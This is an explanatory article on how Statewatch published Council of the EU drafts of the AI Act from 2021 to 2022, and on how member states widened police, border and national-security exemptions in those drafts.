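# Statewatch's publication of Council drafts of the EU AI Act: police, border and national-security exemptions

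## Background: the proposed law, the Council's closed negotiations and Statewatch

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU (the Council) then had to agree on the wording, with equal say, as the Parliament noted in its summary *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Ministers and officials of the 27 member states negotiate in the Council and do much of their drafting in closed meetings, while the Parliament amends bills mostly in the open. Between 2021 and 2023, Statewatch, a civil liberties group in London, published and commented on a series of the Council's internal papers. Most of them concern how tightly the new law should bind police forces, border guards and security services.

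### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) applied its strictest rule, a ban, to police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in publicly accessible spaces. These systems capture faces or other bodily features at a distance and compare them with a reference database, without the user knowing beforehand whether a given person will be there. "Real-time" means that capture, comparison and identification happen without significant delay, as when a street camera checks every passer-by against a watchlist. The Commission argued that such use can make a large part of the population feel constantly watched, discourage people from demonstrating, and leave little time to catch a mistaken match.

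The ban had three exceptions. Police could use the technology where strictly necessary to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children. They could use it to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack. They could also use it to find, identify or prosecute a suspect if the offence was one of the 32 types on the European arrest warrant list and carried a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned.

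Each use would need prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, though in urgent cases police could start without it and request it during or after the operation. The exceptions would apply only in member states that passed their own law allowing them, and each state could allow all, some or none.

The ban did not cover live identification for purposes other than law enforcement, or "post" identification, in which police run the same kind of search on recorded footage. Under treaty protocols, these biometric rules also did not bind Denmark or, in some circumstances, Ireland.

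The second tier, below the bans, covered high-risk systems. A provider could sell such a system only after meeting duties on data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. This tier included both live and "post" remote biometric identification, along with a list of uses by public authorities. The Commission justified classing the listed uses as high-risk by citing the imbalance of power between the state and a suspect or an asylum seeker.

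| Area | Uses the Commission classed as high-risk |
|---|---|
| Policing | Assessing the risk an individual poses; polygraphs and emotion detection; detecting deepfakes; judging the reliability of evidence; predicting offences from profiling, personality traits or past behaviour; profiling during investigations; crime analytics |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Polygraphs and emotion detection; assessing risks posed by people who enter a country or apply for a visa or asylum; checking documents; helping officials examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits |
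| Courts | Helping judges to research and interpret facts and law, and to apply the law to a case |

The Commission left the administrative work of tax and customs authorities off its high-risk list, along with court tasks such as anonymising judgments. Most providers of listed systems would assess those systems themselves, and only remote biometric identification would need assessment by an independent body.

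Providers would also have to register these systems in an EU database run by the Commission, partly so the public could see what was on the market. Because the duty fell on providers, the database would have been a better guide to what companies sold than to which police forces used the systems.

Two clauses in the Commission's proposal limited the Act's scope. The first exempted AI components of the EU's large migration and police databases, run by the agency eu-LISA, if they entered service before the Act had applied for a year. The exemption held unless a later change to the databases' founding laws significantly altered the component's design or purpose. It worked more like a grandfather clause than a delay, though people usually call it a delay. The second clause excluded AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. It did not mention national security, which governments added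 within seven months.

### How a draft moves through the Council

A bill starts in a Council working party, where officials from every member state go through it article by article. It then goes to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, which prepares it for the ministers. Member states take six-month turns chairing this work as the Presidency: Portugal and then Slovenia in 2021, France and Czechia in 2022, Sweden and Spain in 2023. The Presidency writes and circulates redrafts, called compromise texts, to win the others' agreement. Once enough governments agree, ministers adopt a general approach, the Council's negotiating position. The Council, the Parliament and the Commission then settle the final law in closed negotiations called trilogues.

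The Council's negotiations produce a great deal of paper by design. Under the Council of the EU's rules of procedure (2024 version), a delegation that dislikes a passage should propose other wording in writing, while one that agrees should stay silent in the meeting, and the chair takes silence as agreement in principle. Because agreement mostly goes unrecorded, a file of national comments will make governments look more hostile to a bill than they were.

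The AI Act went to the Council's Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, a natural choice for a bill that the Commission had based mainly on the EU's power to regulate the internal market. According to the Council of the EU's progress report on the proposal (November 2021), the group began work in April 2021 under Portugal's Council presidency. On 5 October, Slovenia, which then held the presidency, asked member states for written comments on the first 29 articles, and 18 replied.

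The Council's telecoms working party remained in charge of drafting throughout, but interior ministries were not content to leave police powers to telecoms officials. *The proposed AI Regulation* (Council of the EU, 2021) records that interior ministers asked in June and again in July 2021 for a closer assessment of how the Act would affect law enforcement. The ministries had their own forum in COSI, the Council's standing committee on internal security, whose members took up the same request. The Council of the EU's minutes of COSI's September meeting (2021) link this request directly to a workshop on policing that Slovenia arranged for 30 September. Justice officials discussed the bill separately in a committee known as CATS, on the basis of the Council of the EU's *Justice aspects of Artificial intelligence* (2021).

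Interior ministers sit in the Council by right, and a law on police technology concerns them, so their involvement was not irregular. Outsiders had trouble following the negotiations because they were spread across several sets of meetings and most of the papers were marked LIMITE.

The LIMITE marking restricts a paper's distribution, but it is not a security classification such as "secret". Under guidelines from the Council of the EU (2016), a paper that falls under none of the legal exceptions to public access should not carry the marking, and officials should publish it as soon as they circulate it. In practice, officials used the marking generously. For example, the slides in which the Commission official Kilian Gross took the working party through the bill's prohibitions were marked LIMITE, although they explained a text that was already public (Gross, 2021, in *AI Act proposal*).

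### The right to see the papers

Anyone may ask for a LIMITE paper under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law, which aims to give the widest possible access, subject to exceptions. The important exception for unfinished laws is Article 4(3), under which an institution refuses access while a decision is pending if release would "seriously undermine" its decision-making, unless an overriding public interest favours release. An applicant who is refused can ask the Council to reconsider, and then go to the EU's General Court.

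The Council has a case for withholding papers. In a 2018 note on transparency, the Council of the EU accepted that it should publish more legislative papers, and earlier, but wanted to keep "the necessary space for reflection and negotiations". Its lawyers gave fuller reasons in a later court case, recorded in the General Court of the EU's judgment *Emilio De Capitani v Council of the European Union* (2025). They argued that officials in working parties speak at a technical level without committing their governments, and that their early comments often change. Publishing those comments would show which concessions each state had sought or accepted, and so weaken the Council's position in negotiations with the Parliament. A government might also criticise a draft and then have to defend it when it held the Presidency. France added that the disputed papers showed some states' red lines and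 other states' flexibility, which hostile outsiders could exploit. The general approach, which is the position that counts politically, is public anyway.

The argument for confidentiality is partly persuasive, because a negotiator who gives way in public faces political consequences at home and may concede less. But governments disagree about how much weight the argument deserves. Belgium, Finland and Sweden argued for disclosure in the same court case.

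The judges have mostly sided with the applicants. In *Council v Access Info Europe* (C-280/11 P), in 2013, the Court of Justice upheld a ruling that the Council could not black out the names of the states behind proposals in a legislative paper. Ten years later the General Court decided *De Capitani v Council* (T-163/21), which Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official, had brought over papers on company accounts. As the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *The Council must grant access to documents* (2023) explains, the judges rejected the Council's grounds one after another:

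- The subject was difficult, but the papers held ordinary drafting comments, and the Council had pointed to nothing in them that was especially sensitive.
- The talks were preliminary, but a person who asks for a draft knows that it will change.
- The Council had no tangible evidence that release would damage cooperation between governments, nor reason to expect more outside pressure than any legislator faces.
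- Calling the papers "technical" was irrelevant, since officials in a working party speak for their governments.

De Capitani won only in part, because the court refused to recognise an unconditional right to legislative papers. He told Agence Europe, in *EU Council must grant access on request to documents*, that he had "mixed feelings" because people would still have to ask for them. The General Court of the EU confirmed in 2025 that an applicant cannot use an access request to make the Council put a paper on its public register.

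That second case is the closer parallel to the AI Act, because it concerned two compilations of member states' comments on migration laws. The court annulled the refusal, finding the Council's reasons so general that they could apply to any such file. It declined to consider France's more specific arguments because the Council had not included them in its decision. A court might therefore uphold a better-argued refusal.

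Delay is the bigger problem for anyone hoping to influence a law. De Capitani asked for the migration papers in March 2023. The Council and the Parliament adopted the laws in May 2024, the Council opened the two files that September, and the judgment came in October 2025. The General Court first examined the conditions for access to working-party papers in its 2023 ruling, seven weeks after ministers had adopted their general approach on the AI Act.

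Requests for documents often succeed without a lawsuit. Of the 33 working papers De Capitani asked for in March 2023, the Council released 27 in full and three in part within seven weeks. It withheld the compilations, which show what each member state wants.

### Statewatch and where its papers came from

Statewatch has worked on policing, borders and secrecy in the EU since 1991. It is a registered charity and a member of European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights groups that campaigned on the AI Act. It does not claim to be neutral. In the Statewatch report *Automating Authority*, Jones and Lanneau (2025) count police and border forces among "the repressive agencies of the state" and argue that secrecy about their techniques "simply increases impunity". Statewatch's headlines reflect the same outlook. When Portugal circulated a discussion paper titled "High risk AI applications: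 internal security outlook", Statewatch (2021) announced that the Council was setting the scene "to weaken proposed safeguards". This is an interpretation, though it may be a fair one. Statewatch usually posts the original file beside its commentary, so readers can judge for themselves.

Statewatch got the files in several ways. Access requests were slow but produced the most. In January 2022 Statewatch published the Council's response to one request, which consisted of Presidency notes, Commission slides, the report of the September policing workshop, and comments from Portugal, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria and Slovakia. These documents all date from between May and November 2021.

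Other papers appeared too quickly to have been released on request. Portugal's discussion paper is dated 12 May 2021, and Statewatch published it before the end of the month, ahead of the ministers' meeting for which Portugal wrote it. The Council has 15 working days to answer a request, so the paper more likely came from an unofficial source. Statewatch (2021) then published the final version, dated 31 May, while the ministers were still meeting.

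Statewatch also put complete drafts online, including the consolidated text that France circulated on 15 June 2022. Where journalists had already reported on a draft, Statewatch contributed the clauses themselves, which lawyers and campaigners need but news stories rarely include.

Statewatch was one of several outlets for Council documents on the Act. Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, kept a public collection of Council drafts that starts with Slovenia's of November 2021; artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Documents* reproduces it. In February 2022 the news publisher Table.Media posted the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a table of comments from 17 member states with some passages deleted. Statewatch's page has comments from only five.

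The Council's own register now holds much of this material, including Portugal's paper, the Council of the EU's *High risk AI applications* (2021), and the Council's first compromise text, from Slovenia. The register also has comments that are missing from Statewatch's January 2022 page, including Denmark's and Italy's. These copies still carry their 2021 dates and LIMITE markings, so the release date is unclear.

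Under the Council of the EU's rules, once a law is adopted, the secretariat must release any remaining preparatory papers not covered by an exception, although a member state can block those that show its own position. The Council adopted the AI Act on 21 May 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted AI Act including data protection measures for high-risk AI systems*. The secretariat released the papers on the migration laws four months after their adoption. On the same timetable, the AI Act working papers would have appeared in the register in the second half of 2024.

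The Council does, however, publish progress reports to ministers when they go on a ministerial agenda, according to its own 2019 description of its practice. The November 2021 report states that Slovenia's draft extended the purposes for which police could use live biometric identification, so the public could probably have learned this from the Council itself by December 2021. But Statewatch's readers had Portugal's May 2021 paper about three years before the rules obliged the Council to release it.

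## 2021: interior ministries' first objections and the Slovenian draft

Portugal wrote its May 2021 paper for a debate among interior ministers on 8 June. The Council of the EU put a first version of the paper on COSI's agenda for 19 May, and Portugal asked the officials there which points ministers should raise. Portugal listed doubts, mostly as matters to "assess", and proposed no amendments. Slovenia acted on some of these doubts in November.

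### Portugal's case against the police clauses

In the final version of the Council of the EU's paper *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Portugal questioned whether it was proportionate to ban police from using live facial recognition when other bodies could go on using it. The AI Act would not ban a shopping centre from running the same cameras. The centre would only have to fit one of the exceptions in the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. On this view, the bill denied the technology to the police, the only users with a duty to find missing children, while allowing it to others.

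The high-risk list raised a similar difficulty, because the same application could be high-risk in a police station but not in a company. Portugal cited an October 2020 position paper in which 14 governments, including its own, argued that a system's risk depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, not on the sector alone.

Portugal also warned that the list covered so many kinds of police software that the duties might discourage private firms from supplying it and hold back public developers. Criminals, it said, would meanwhile use AI without any rules. Portugal therefore suggested a separate impact assessment for home affairs before the EU set limits whose effects nobody yet knew.

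The point about the ban is stronger than the warning about suppliers, because the risk the Commission described, that people would feel watched in public, does not depend much on who owns the camera. The warning may have been right, but Portugal named no firm that would leave the market and no tool that police would lose. It also did not address the Commission's reason for treating police differently, which was that a mistake by police software can lead to an arrest.

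In the first version of the paper, Portugal had wrongly claimed that uses of biometric identification outside policing "are not considered as problematic". It had also described the ban's limits correctly but left them out of the sentence that questioned whether the ban was proportionate. In the final version, Portugal corrected both points and added that any assessment should consider the regulation's benefits, notably greater public trust and tools that meet existing standards of accountability. Statewatch quoted that passage when it published the final version. Portugal also added tougher lines, including the remark about criminals and a warning against "unnecessarily limiting" technology.

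Statewatch had said of the first version that the Commission's safeguards were weaker than they could be and yet "already too much for interior ministries". It also accused Portugal of protecting "cosy relationships" between the state and private companies, but this was Statewatch's own interpretation, as Portugal mentioned no particular company or contract. The claim about interior ministries was more accurate, though the ministers were milder than Statewatch expected. According to the official record of the June meeting by the Council of the EU (2021), they generally welcomed the bill. A majority backed the call for a fuller impact assessment. Some wanted a separate law for AI in justice and home affairs, and a number wanted to define high risk by a system's purpose and impact instead of by its technology or sector.

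### What the Commission told interior officials

The Commission was meanwhile telling home-affairs officials that the bill would be easy to comply with. Statewatch's *European Commission*, a web post of 28 September 2021, quotes slides, obtained through an access request, that Commission staff had shown in May to an expert group on AI in home affairs. One stated aim was "to decrease administrative burden on home affairs authorities", to avoid hampering innovation and tools that the authorities build themselves.

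That line was one of several aims on the slide, and the audience was people the Commission needed to reassure. Statewatch put it in its headline, where it reads like the purpose of the whole Act. The bill created duties for police software where few had existed, so "decrease" presumably meant lighter duties than the Commission might otherwise have proposed.

Another aim was to avoid delaying the EU's large databases for migration, borders and security, such as Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, and ETIAS, the planned system for authorising visa-free travel. The slide, as Statewatch quotes it, wrongly describes the Act as applying "only" to AI components that enter service within 36 months of the law's entry into force, when the proposal exempted exactly those components. The 36 months are the two years before the Act would apply, plus an extra year for these databases.

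In the slides on biometrics, Commission staff had added notes on how broadly each exception to the ban could apply. The exception for victims of crime could cover missing persons "where crime cannot be excluded". The one for threats to life could cover a vulnerable missing person who urgently needed medication. Police looking for a suspect would not need to have issued a European arrest warrant, even though the list of offences came from the law on those warrants. The notes did not change the proposal, but they suggest that the exceptions were broader than they appear from the text alone. The slides also listed the safeguards, including that two experts confirm each match.

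### The September workshop

Interior ministries were not satisfied. For the workshop on policing that Slovenia held on 30 September, the Council of the EU circulated a list of questions from member states, without naming the state behind each one. Some states sought more leeway. The questions included whether the ban would bind national security services, and whether police at sensitive sites, such as parts of airports, should be confined to the listed purposes. Another was whether a force could keep a tool out of the public database if publication would hinder an investigation or endanger people. There was also a question following up Portugal's point, about whether the GDPR's exceptions for private users were in fact wider than those for police.

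Other questions suggest that interior ministries were not interested only in looser rules. Governments asked whether people had an effective remedy against AI used by police, how the bill would eliminate bias, and whether member states could keep stricter national rules on transparency or evidence.

Slovenia circulated the Council of the EU's *Report on the JHA/law enforcement online workshop on the proposed AI Act* (2021), where "JHA" stands for justice and home affairs, on 29 October. Slovenia wrote in a later progress report that police and telecoms experts had discussed the definition of AI, live biometric identification, and the bill's effects on procedures, costs and the supply of products.

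In a note of 8 September setting out justice officials' concerns, the Council of the EU warned that some police entries on the high-risk list might cover systems with little influence on the decision in a case. It also asked whether the bill covered prisons well enough, since courts do not make every decision about how a prisoner serves a sentence.

### Slovenia's November draft

Slovenia's redraft of 29 November 2021 covered mainly Articles 1 to 7 and the first three annexes of the European Commission's proposal. A week earlier, Slovenia had summarised the changes for ambassadors and ministers in a progress report. The report does not always match the redraft, which is the better source for what changed.

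**Use on behalf of police.** Slovenia reworded the ban to cover live identification "by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf". It explained in the progress report that other actors could therefore use such systems for the police, a point Statewatch highlighted. Slovenia accepted that police might hire contractors, but the new wording also made those contractors subject to the ban and its conditions. The Commission had defined law enforcement as activities by law enforcement authorities, so a firm scanning crowds for the police might have argued that the ban did not apply to it. Slovenia made the same addition to the police and migration entries on the high-risk list.

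Slovenia widened the exception for threats to life or physical safety to cover threats to health and to critical infrastructure, which it defined as assets or systems necessary for services essential to society or the economy. It also crossed out the word "imminent". Plain-text copies of the draft don't show this deletion, perhaps the largest change in the clause, because they lose the strikethrough and print the old and new words together. Under the Slovenian wording, police could have watched the area around a power station because of a specific and substantial threat that was months away and endangered nobody's life.

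Slovenia's draft would also have let police search for convicts, such as escaped prisoners, as well as suspects. Slovenia called all these changes a slight extension, which is a fair description of the addition of convicts.

Slovenia's redraft tightened the authorisation rule for urgent cases. Police could no longer wait until after the operation to ask for permission. They had to ask without undue delay while the system was still running, and stop at once if permission was refused. In the progress report, Slovenia wrote that it had "extended" the authorisation process along with the purposes, a sentence Statewatch quoted and which a reader would naturally take to mean looser control.

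Slovenia deleted crime analytics, software that searches large data sets for unknown patterns or hidden relationships, from the high-risk list. Providers of such tools would no longer have had to meet the Act's duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Portugal had pointed out in May that the entry would affect some of the tools of Europol, the EU's police agency. Slovenia gave no reason for the deletion in either document. Profiling individuals in an investigation and predicting offences from profiles stayed on the list, so a tool that turned up a name would still have been high-risk if it counted as profiling, but not if it counted as analytics.

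Slovenia reported that it had narrowed the entry on deepfake detection, but it had only inserted the words "for law enforcement purposes". The rules would still cover a detective checking evidence, though they might no longer cover a police press office checking a video it had been sent.

Slovenia removed nothing from the migration and border entries.

**National security.** The Slovenian draft excluded AI "developed or used exclusively for military or national security purposes" from the Act. It was the first Council draft to exclude national security. Slovenia presented the exclusion as a clarification, because the EU treaty leaves national security to each member state alone. Because of the word "exclusively", a system that a security service shared with the police would not qualify. But Slovenia did not define national security. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles,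 it wrote that a system built only for the military would come under the Act if someone used it for anything else, but it did not write the same about systems built for national security. Read literally, the draft might have exempted software developed for an intelligence service and later passed to the police.

Slovenia also responded to Portugal's complaint about private users, but only in a recital, where it explained that the GDPR already prohibits identifying people by their biometric data unless an exception applies. This did not settle whether the exceptions for private users were wider.

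### What governments had asked for

The Council of the EU's table of comments from 17 governments shows support for the national-security clause. The Netherlands asked for an explicit exclusion because national security is exclusively a matter for member states. France also wanted one. The Commission had said that national security was by nature outside the law's scope, but several institutions, apparently French ones, feared that the EU's Court of Justice might decide otherwise if the text didn't mention it. Before releasing the table, the Council deleted a passage that followed France's version of the recital on military AI, but it kept France's explanation of the national-security exclusion.

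France wanted more than that. It proposed recitals stating that:

- the law should allow justified, proportionate and controlled use of AI for public security;
- transparency duties should not force out information that the public interest requires to be secret;
- the law was not meant to stop security forces from adapting their tools to those of criminals.

France also wanted the text to say that prisons are not publicly accessible spaces, so that the ban would not cover cameras there. The Commission had told France it agreed, but Slovenia left the point out of the recital.

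Slovakia, one of the five governments whose comments Statewatch released in January 2022, took a mixed position. It asked for a legal opinion on whether the EU had the power to regulate public security, or private companies' sales of AI to national security bodies. But it also wanted protection of fundamental rights to be as explicit and effective as protection of safety. It argued, with good reason, that if the Act fully harmonised the rules, every use it did not forbid or restrict would automatically count as legitimate.

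The Netherlands, too, combined its exclusion with concern for safeguards. It did not want the Act to override national rules requiring public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, and it was examining whether people affected by AI had enough legal protection. Belgium, also among Statewatch's five, asked for a balance between common rules and the needs of particular sectors such as policing. Czechia still doubted that one law should cover every sector, including law enforcement. Sweden wanted a clearer explanation of how the Act related to the GDPR and to the separate directive on police data.

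### Who took the papers up

Statewatch put both Slovenian documents online on 29 November, the day before the telecoms working party discussed the draft. Biometric Update's trade-press report *Mass biometric surveillance in the EU* (2021) credited Statewatch and relied on its quotations. It said the Council "intends to simplify rules" on mass biometric surveillance. This was an overstatement, because the text was only a first draft from one Presidency, and it made the rule on urgent authorisation stricter.

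European Digital Rights (EDRi), the network to which Statewatch belongs, did not mention it. EDRi's *The EU AI Act and fundamental rights* (2022) criticised the national-security exclusion and the removal of some police data analysis from the high-risk list. It complained that Slovenia had kept the exceptions for live identification, but did not mention that Slovenia had widened them, although that was the news in Statewatch's post. It credited Slovenia with extending the ban on social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or character, to private companies.

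Academic lawyers worked from the draft itself. Malgieri and Tiani (2021), who did not cite Statewatch, noticed the stricter rule on urgent authorisation in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*. They warned that a biometric system built for national security would be exempt even from the ban, and that unregulated crime analytics could produce false correlations and unnecessary arrests. In *Proposed EU AI Act*, Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022) called the national-security exemption perhaps the most significant change. They accepted that EU laws commonly contain such exemptions, but argued that these are usually well defined and that a vague one could let governments deploy mass surveillance.

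Statewatch may not have been the only source of the draft. Sidley's *EU Council Publishes Changes to Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal*, a law firm's note to clients, treated the draft as published by Slovenia, and Central European Times' *Progress report pushes EU’s AI Act forward* (2021) described Slovenia as releasing the progress report. The draft and the progress report were both marked LIMITE, so either outlet could have mistaken a leaked copy for an official one. In any case, Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU ministers to take stock of EU Council Presidency’s work* shows that the national-security clause was news in Brussels before telecoms ministers met on 3 December.

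## 2022: the French and Czech drafts and the Council's common position

France took over the Presidency in January 2022 and redrafted the rest of the bill in instalments. Statewatch (2022) published the first, on the requirements for high-risk systems, in January, about two weeks after France circulated it. In February, Statewatch (2022) published the second, on the duties of the companies that provide these systems and the bodies that use them. In April, France collected the clauses that affected police, courts and borders in a single paper and called a meeting of the telecoms working party on 7 April to discuss only these clauses. It also invited justice and interior officials, to give them another chance to contribute.

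### France's April paper

Euractiv, a Brussels news site, reported on the paper first. On the day of the meeting, Statewatch's *Plans to loosen controls on law enforcement use of artificial intelligence* quoted Euractiv's summary and linked to the full French text. That text, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), supports only part of the summary.

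Before a high-risk system is sold or used, it has to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 47 of the Commission's proposal allowed a national regulator to let a system into use before the check was complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security. France added a paragraph that applied only to police. In an urgent case, they could start using the system without the regulator's permission, provided they asked for it "without undue delay" during or after the use. If the regulator refused, they had to stop at once, but France did not require them to discard what the system had already produced.

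France wrote that police needed more flexibility in urgent cases and that the new paragraph would match the authorisation rule for live biometric identification. The second reason is weak, because Slovenia's November draft had just required police to request that authorisation while the system was still running. France also deleted a procedure that gave the Commission and other member states 15 days to object when a regulator waived the check. It wanted the rules to resemble those for medical devices and to leave governments more discretion.

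Jones and Lanneau later objected that emergency clauses of this kind assume there are AI systems that can deal with an emergency, and that the Act gives no example of one. But after a bombing, for example, police might want to run newly bought software over thousands of hours of footage. The better objection is that an unchecked system is more likely to pick out the wrong person, when officers are under pressure to act on the result.

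France kept Slovenia's wider grounds for live biometric identification and extended the ground for identifying suspects. That ground already covered offences on the European arrest warrant list, and France added other specific offences with a maximum sentence of at least five years under national law. The exception would therefore have varied with each country's criminal code, and a national parliament could have widened it by raising a maximum sentence.

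Euractiv also credited France with dropping the word "imminent" and adding infrastructure to the list of things police could protect. Slovenia had made both changes four months earlier, in a draft that Statewatch had published, but Statewatch repeated Euractiv's summary without correcting it.

France proposed another exception, in square brackets to mark it for further discussion. The ban would not apply when a person refused or was unable to identify themselves to an officer with the power to check identities. Checking one person's face is far less intrusive than scanning a crowd, but the clause itself set no minimum level of seriousness and left the conditions to existing law on identity checks.

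Under the French text, providers would still have registered high-risk systems for policing, migration and asylum in the public database, but their descriptions of each system's purpose would no longer have covered "the specific context and conditions of use". The public could have found out which company sold which product in which countries, and roughly what it was for, but not the situations in which police or border guards used it. This would have been a real loss, but a smaller one than Statewatch's readers were told, because Euractiv's summary wrongly said that France wanted to leave these systems out of the database altogether.

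Some of France's other changes attracted less notice:

- Police would not have to tell people that they were using emotion recognition on them, if the law allowed its use in a criminal investigation.
- In the clause on who should supervise police systems, France moved data protection authorities from first place to second, to show that they need not be a government's first choice.
- Two people would have to verify a biometric match separately before anyone acted on it, although the user of the system could be one of them.
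- Member states could impose transparency duties beyond those in the Act.

France gave its general reasons in a progress report of 16 May, saying that it had taken account of the "particular constraints" of law enforcement and had sought flexibility for urgent cases. According to the report, some governments wanted stricter limits on live identification, while others wanted fewer bans and fewer police systems classed as high-risk. Some had also asked for a separate law or chapter for policing and migration, but the "vast majority" preferred a single set of rules for all sectors.

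On 15 June France circulated a consolidated text of the whole bill, which Statewatch published online the next day. Most of the new changes were in the recitals. France also revised the rules on regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings in which developers test AI systems under official supervision. It dropped its earlier proposal for a new legal basis for collecting personal data in sandboxes, because the proposal could be challenged in court as a breach of the GDPR. But it expanded the list of public-interest fields in which developers could reuse data that others had already collected. Governments discussed the text on 17 June, and Agence Europe's *French Presidency of EU Council clarifies possibilities of use for biometric recognition* reported that France wanted a "functional" definition of biometric identification.

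### The Czech draft and "sensitive operational data"

Czechia, which took over the Council presidency in July, first asked governments to choose between options on four disputed issues, including the high-risk list and the national-security exclusion. It wrote the most popular options into its second draft. A third draft followed in two parts in September. The second part, Council paper 12549/22, is dated 23 September, and Statewatch published it on 29 September, the day the working party was due to discuss it.

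Czechia said under "Other changes" in the cover note that it had made explicit "a specific carve-out for sensitive operational data" of police in six articles. Statewatch's *Council Presidency seeks more secrecy over police use of AI technology* went through each of them.

| Article | Duty that would no longer cover this data | Authorities protected |
|---|---|---|
| 29(4) | Users warn the provider or distributor if a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Police |
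| 47(2) | Regulators tell the Commission when they let a system into use before its conformity assessment | Police |
| 53(5) | National authorities publish annual reports on sandboxes | Police, border, immigration and asylum authorities |
| 54(1)(j) | Sandbox users publish a short summary of their project, its aims and expected results | Police, border, immigration and asylum authorities |
| 61(2) | Providers monitor how a system performs once it is in use | Police; Statewatch says only that the data is "the same" |
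| 70(2) | Authorities that enforce the Act exchange information | Police; Statewatch says only that the data is "the same" |

Czechia's one-line description in the cover note mentioned only law enforcement, but at least two of the six clauses also covered border, immigration and asylum authorities.

In its cover note to the Council of the EU's September draft, Czechia gave no reason for the carve-out. It wrote that it had made the protection "explicit", which implied that police already had it. The Council did not justify the change until December, when it cited the need to keep such data confidential. That need is obvious for some of the duties. For example, a police force could hardly name a suspect in a live investigation in a warning under Article 29(4), because the warning goes to a private company. The argument is weaker for Article 70(2), where the information passes between public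 authorities, which the draft already bound to confidentiality.

Statewatch asked what counts as sensitive operational data, and whether the term covers only the data or also "the algorithms and systems it feeds". The natural reading is that the clauses protect data but leave the duties in place. A police force whose facial recognition tool kept misidentifying people would still have to warn the provider, but could leave out the details of the cases. That reading is less certain for a sandbox project, where the expected results of a police tool might themselves reveal how an investigation works. Since the force holds the data, it would usually be the first to decide what was sensitive.

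In their 2025 report for Statewatch, Jones and Lanneau wrote that it was "unclear when or by whom" the term entered the text. A Statewatch article from three years earlier shows that Czechia introduced it in September 2022. In April 2022, France had added a sentence to Article 61 protecting the confidentiality of information held by police, and Czechia used the new term to extend that protection to five more articles. It is still unknown which government asked for the change. Czechia drew on written comments that member states had sent by 2 September, but did not say whose comments led to which change.

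Developers who test an AI system in real conditions normally need the informed consent of the people they test it on. Czechia added an exception for police. Statewatch's article did not mention this change, which could matter more to the people concerned than the changes it did mention. Czechia also tightened the registration rules by requiring certain public bodies that use high-risk systems to register in the EU database, where previously only providers had to.

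### The general approach of December 2022

Ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December. In the Council's press release, *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022), Ivan Bartoš, the Czech deputy prime minister, called it "a delicate balance" between innovation and fundamental rights. The Council said it had "clarified" when police could use live biometric identification and had changed several provisions to reflect the "specificities" of police work. It also made the exclusion of national security, defence and military purposes explicit.

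The press release's word "clarified" understates the change to live identification, since the exceptions had grown in number and scope since the Commission's proposal. The Council also presented the registration of public bodies in the database as a gain in transparency, but did not mention that police and migration authorities were exempt. In *Annex Detailed recommendations Joint Statement REgulate Police AI*, a list of demands for the later negotiations, campaigners asked negotiators to reject clauses in the Council's text that exempted these authorities, and the providers of their systems, from registering in the public database. The governments had therefore gone as far as Euractiv reported in April.

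Another change affected every sector. A system on the high-risk list would be exempt from the high-risk rules if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision (Pingen 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). The Council wanted to exclude software that posed little danger, such as a tool for correcting the grammar of an official letter.

Estonia criticised this filter in comments of 4 October 2022, published as the Council of the EU's *MEMBER STATE comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA*. It argued that tools which only advise an official had caused some of the worst harms to fundamental rights. It also argued that a provider could not know in advance how much weight users would give to its product's output, and might avoid the rules by writing into its contracts that customers should treat the output as accessory, whatever they actually did.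 Estonia wanted a precise list of exempt uses instead. Its argument applies especially to policing, where software that scores a person's risk of offending rarely makes the decision itself but may well determine whom officers stop.

Estonia also objected to counting a system's benefits when deciding whether to add it to the high-risk list. It wrote that fundamental rights "cannot be traded off" in this way. Comments like these suggest that the Council's member states did not all want weaker rules.

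Outside critics focused on the police clauses. CDT Europe, a digital-rights group, concluded that the Council had created exemptions for police and migration authorities and weakened the biometric ban. The German group AlgorithmWatch went further, arguing in *the Council's General Approach on the AI Act provides for wide-ranging exemptions* (2022) that the text had so many loopholes that it "now rather enables" remote biometric identification. But some of the gaps it listed came from the Commission's proposal, which had already left private companies, public bodies other than the police, and searches of recorded footage outside the ban.

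AlgorithmWatch had better grounds for its warning that governments could escape the whole Act, including the ban, by invoking national security. Some governments had a similar worry and had asked in the spring for a clearer definition of the term. Meanwhile, France had put square brackets around "exclusively", the word that kept systems shared with the police within the Act.

Statewatch campaigned on the bill as well as publishing the drafts. It issued a briefing on AI and migration in May 2022 and supported a joint statement with other groups in December. In its September article, Statewatch said that it and others had asked the EU institutions to put human rights first, prohibit remote biometric identification, and ban predictive profiling in criminal justice. Campaigners could have based all these demands on the Commission's public proposal. The Council papers were more useful for showing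 how the governments' positions were changing.

### Who asked for the changes

On 24 May 2022, the European Police Chiefs Convention issued a joint declaration that, according to Jones and Lanneau, called for specific exemptions for police forces. The declaration came seven weeks after France's April paper, so it cannot have influenced the French changes, though Czechia may have taken it into account. Computer Weekly reported that Europol also lobbied the Commission for all European police bodies to be able to "use AI tools for investigations" without the Act's limitations.

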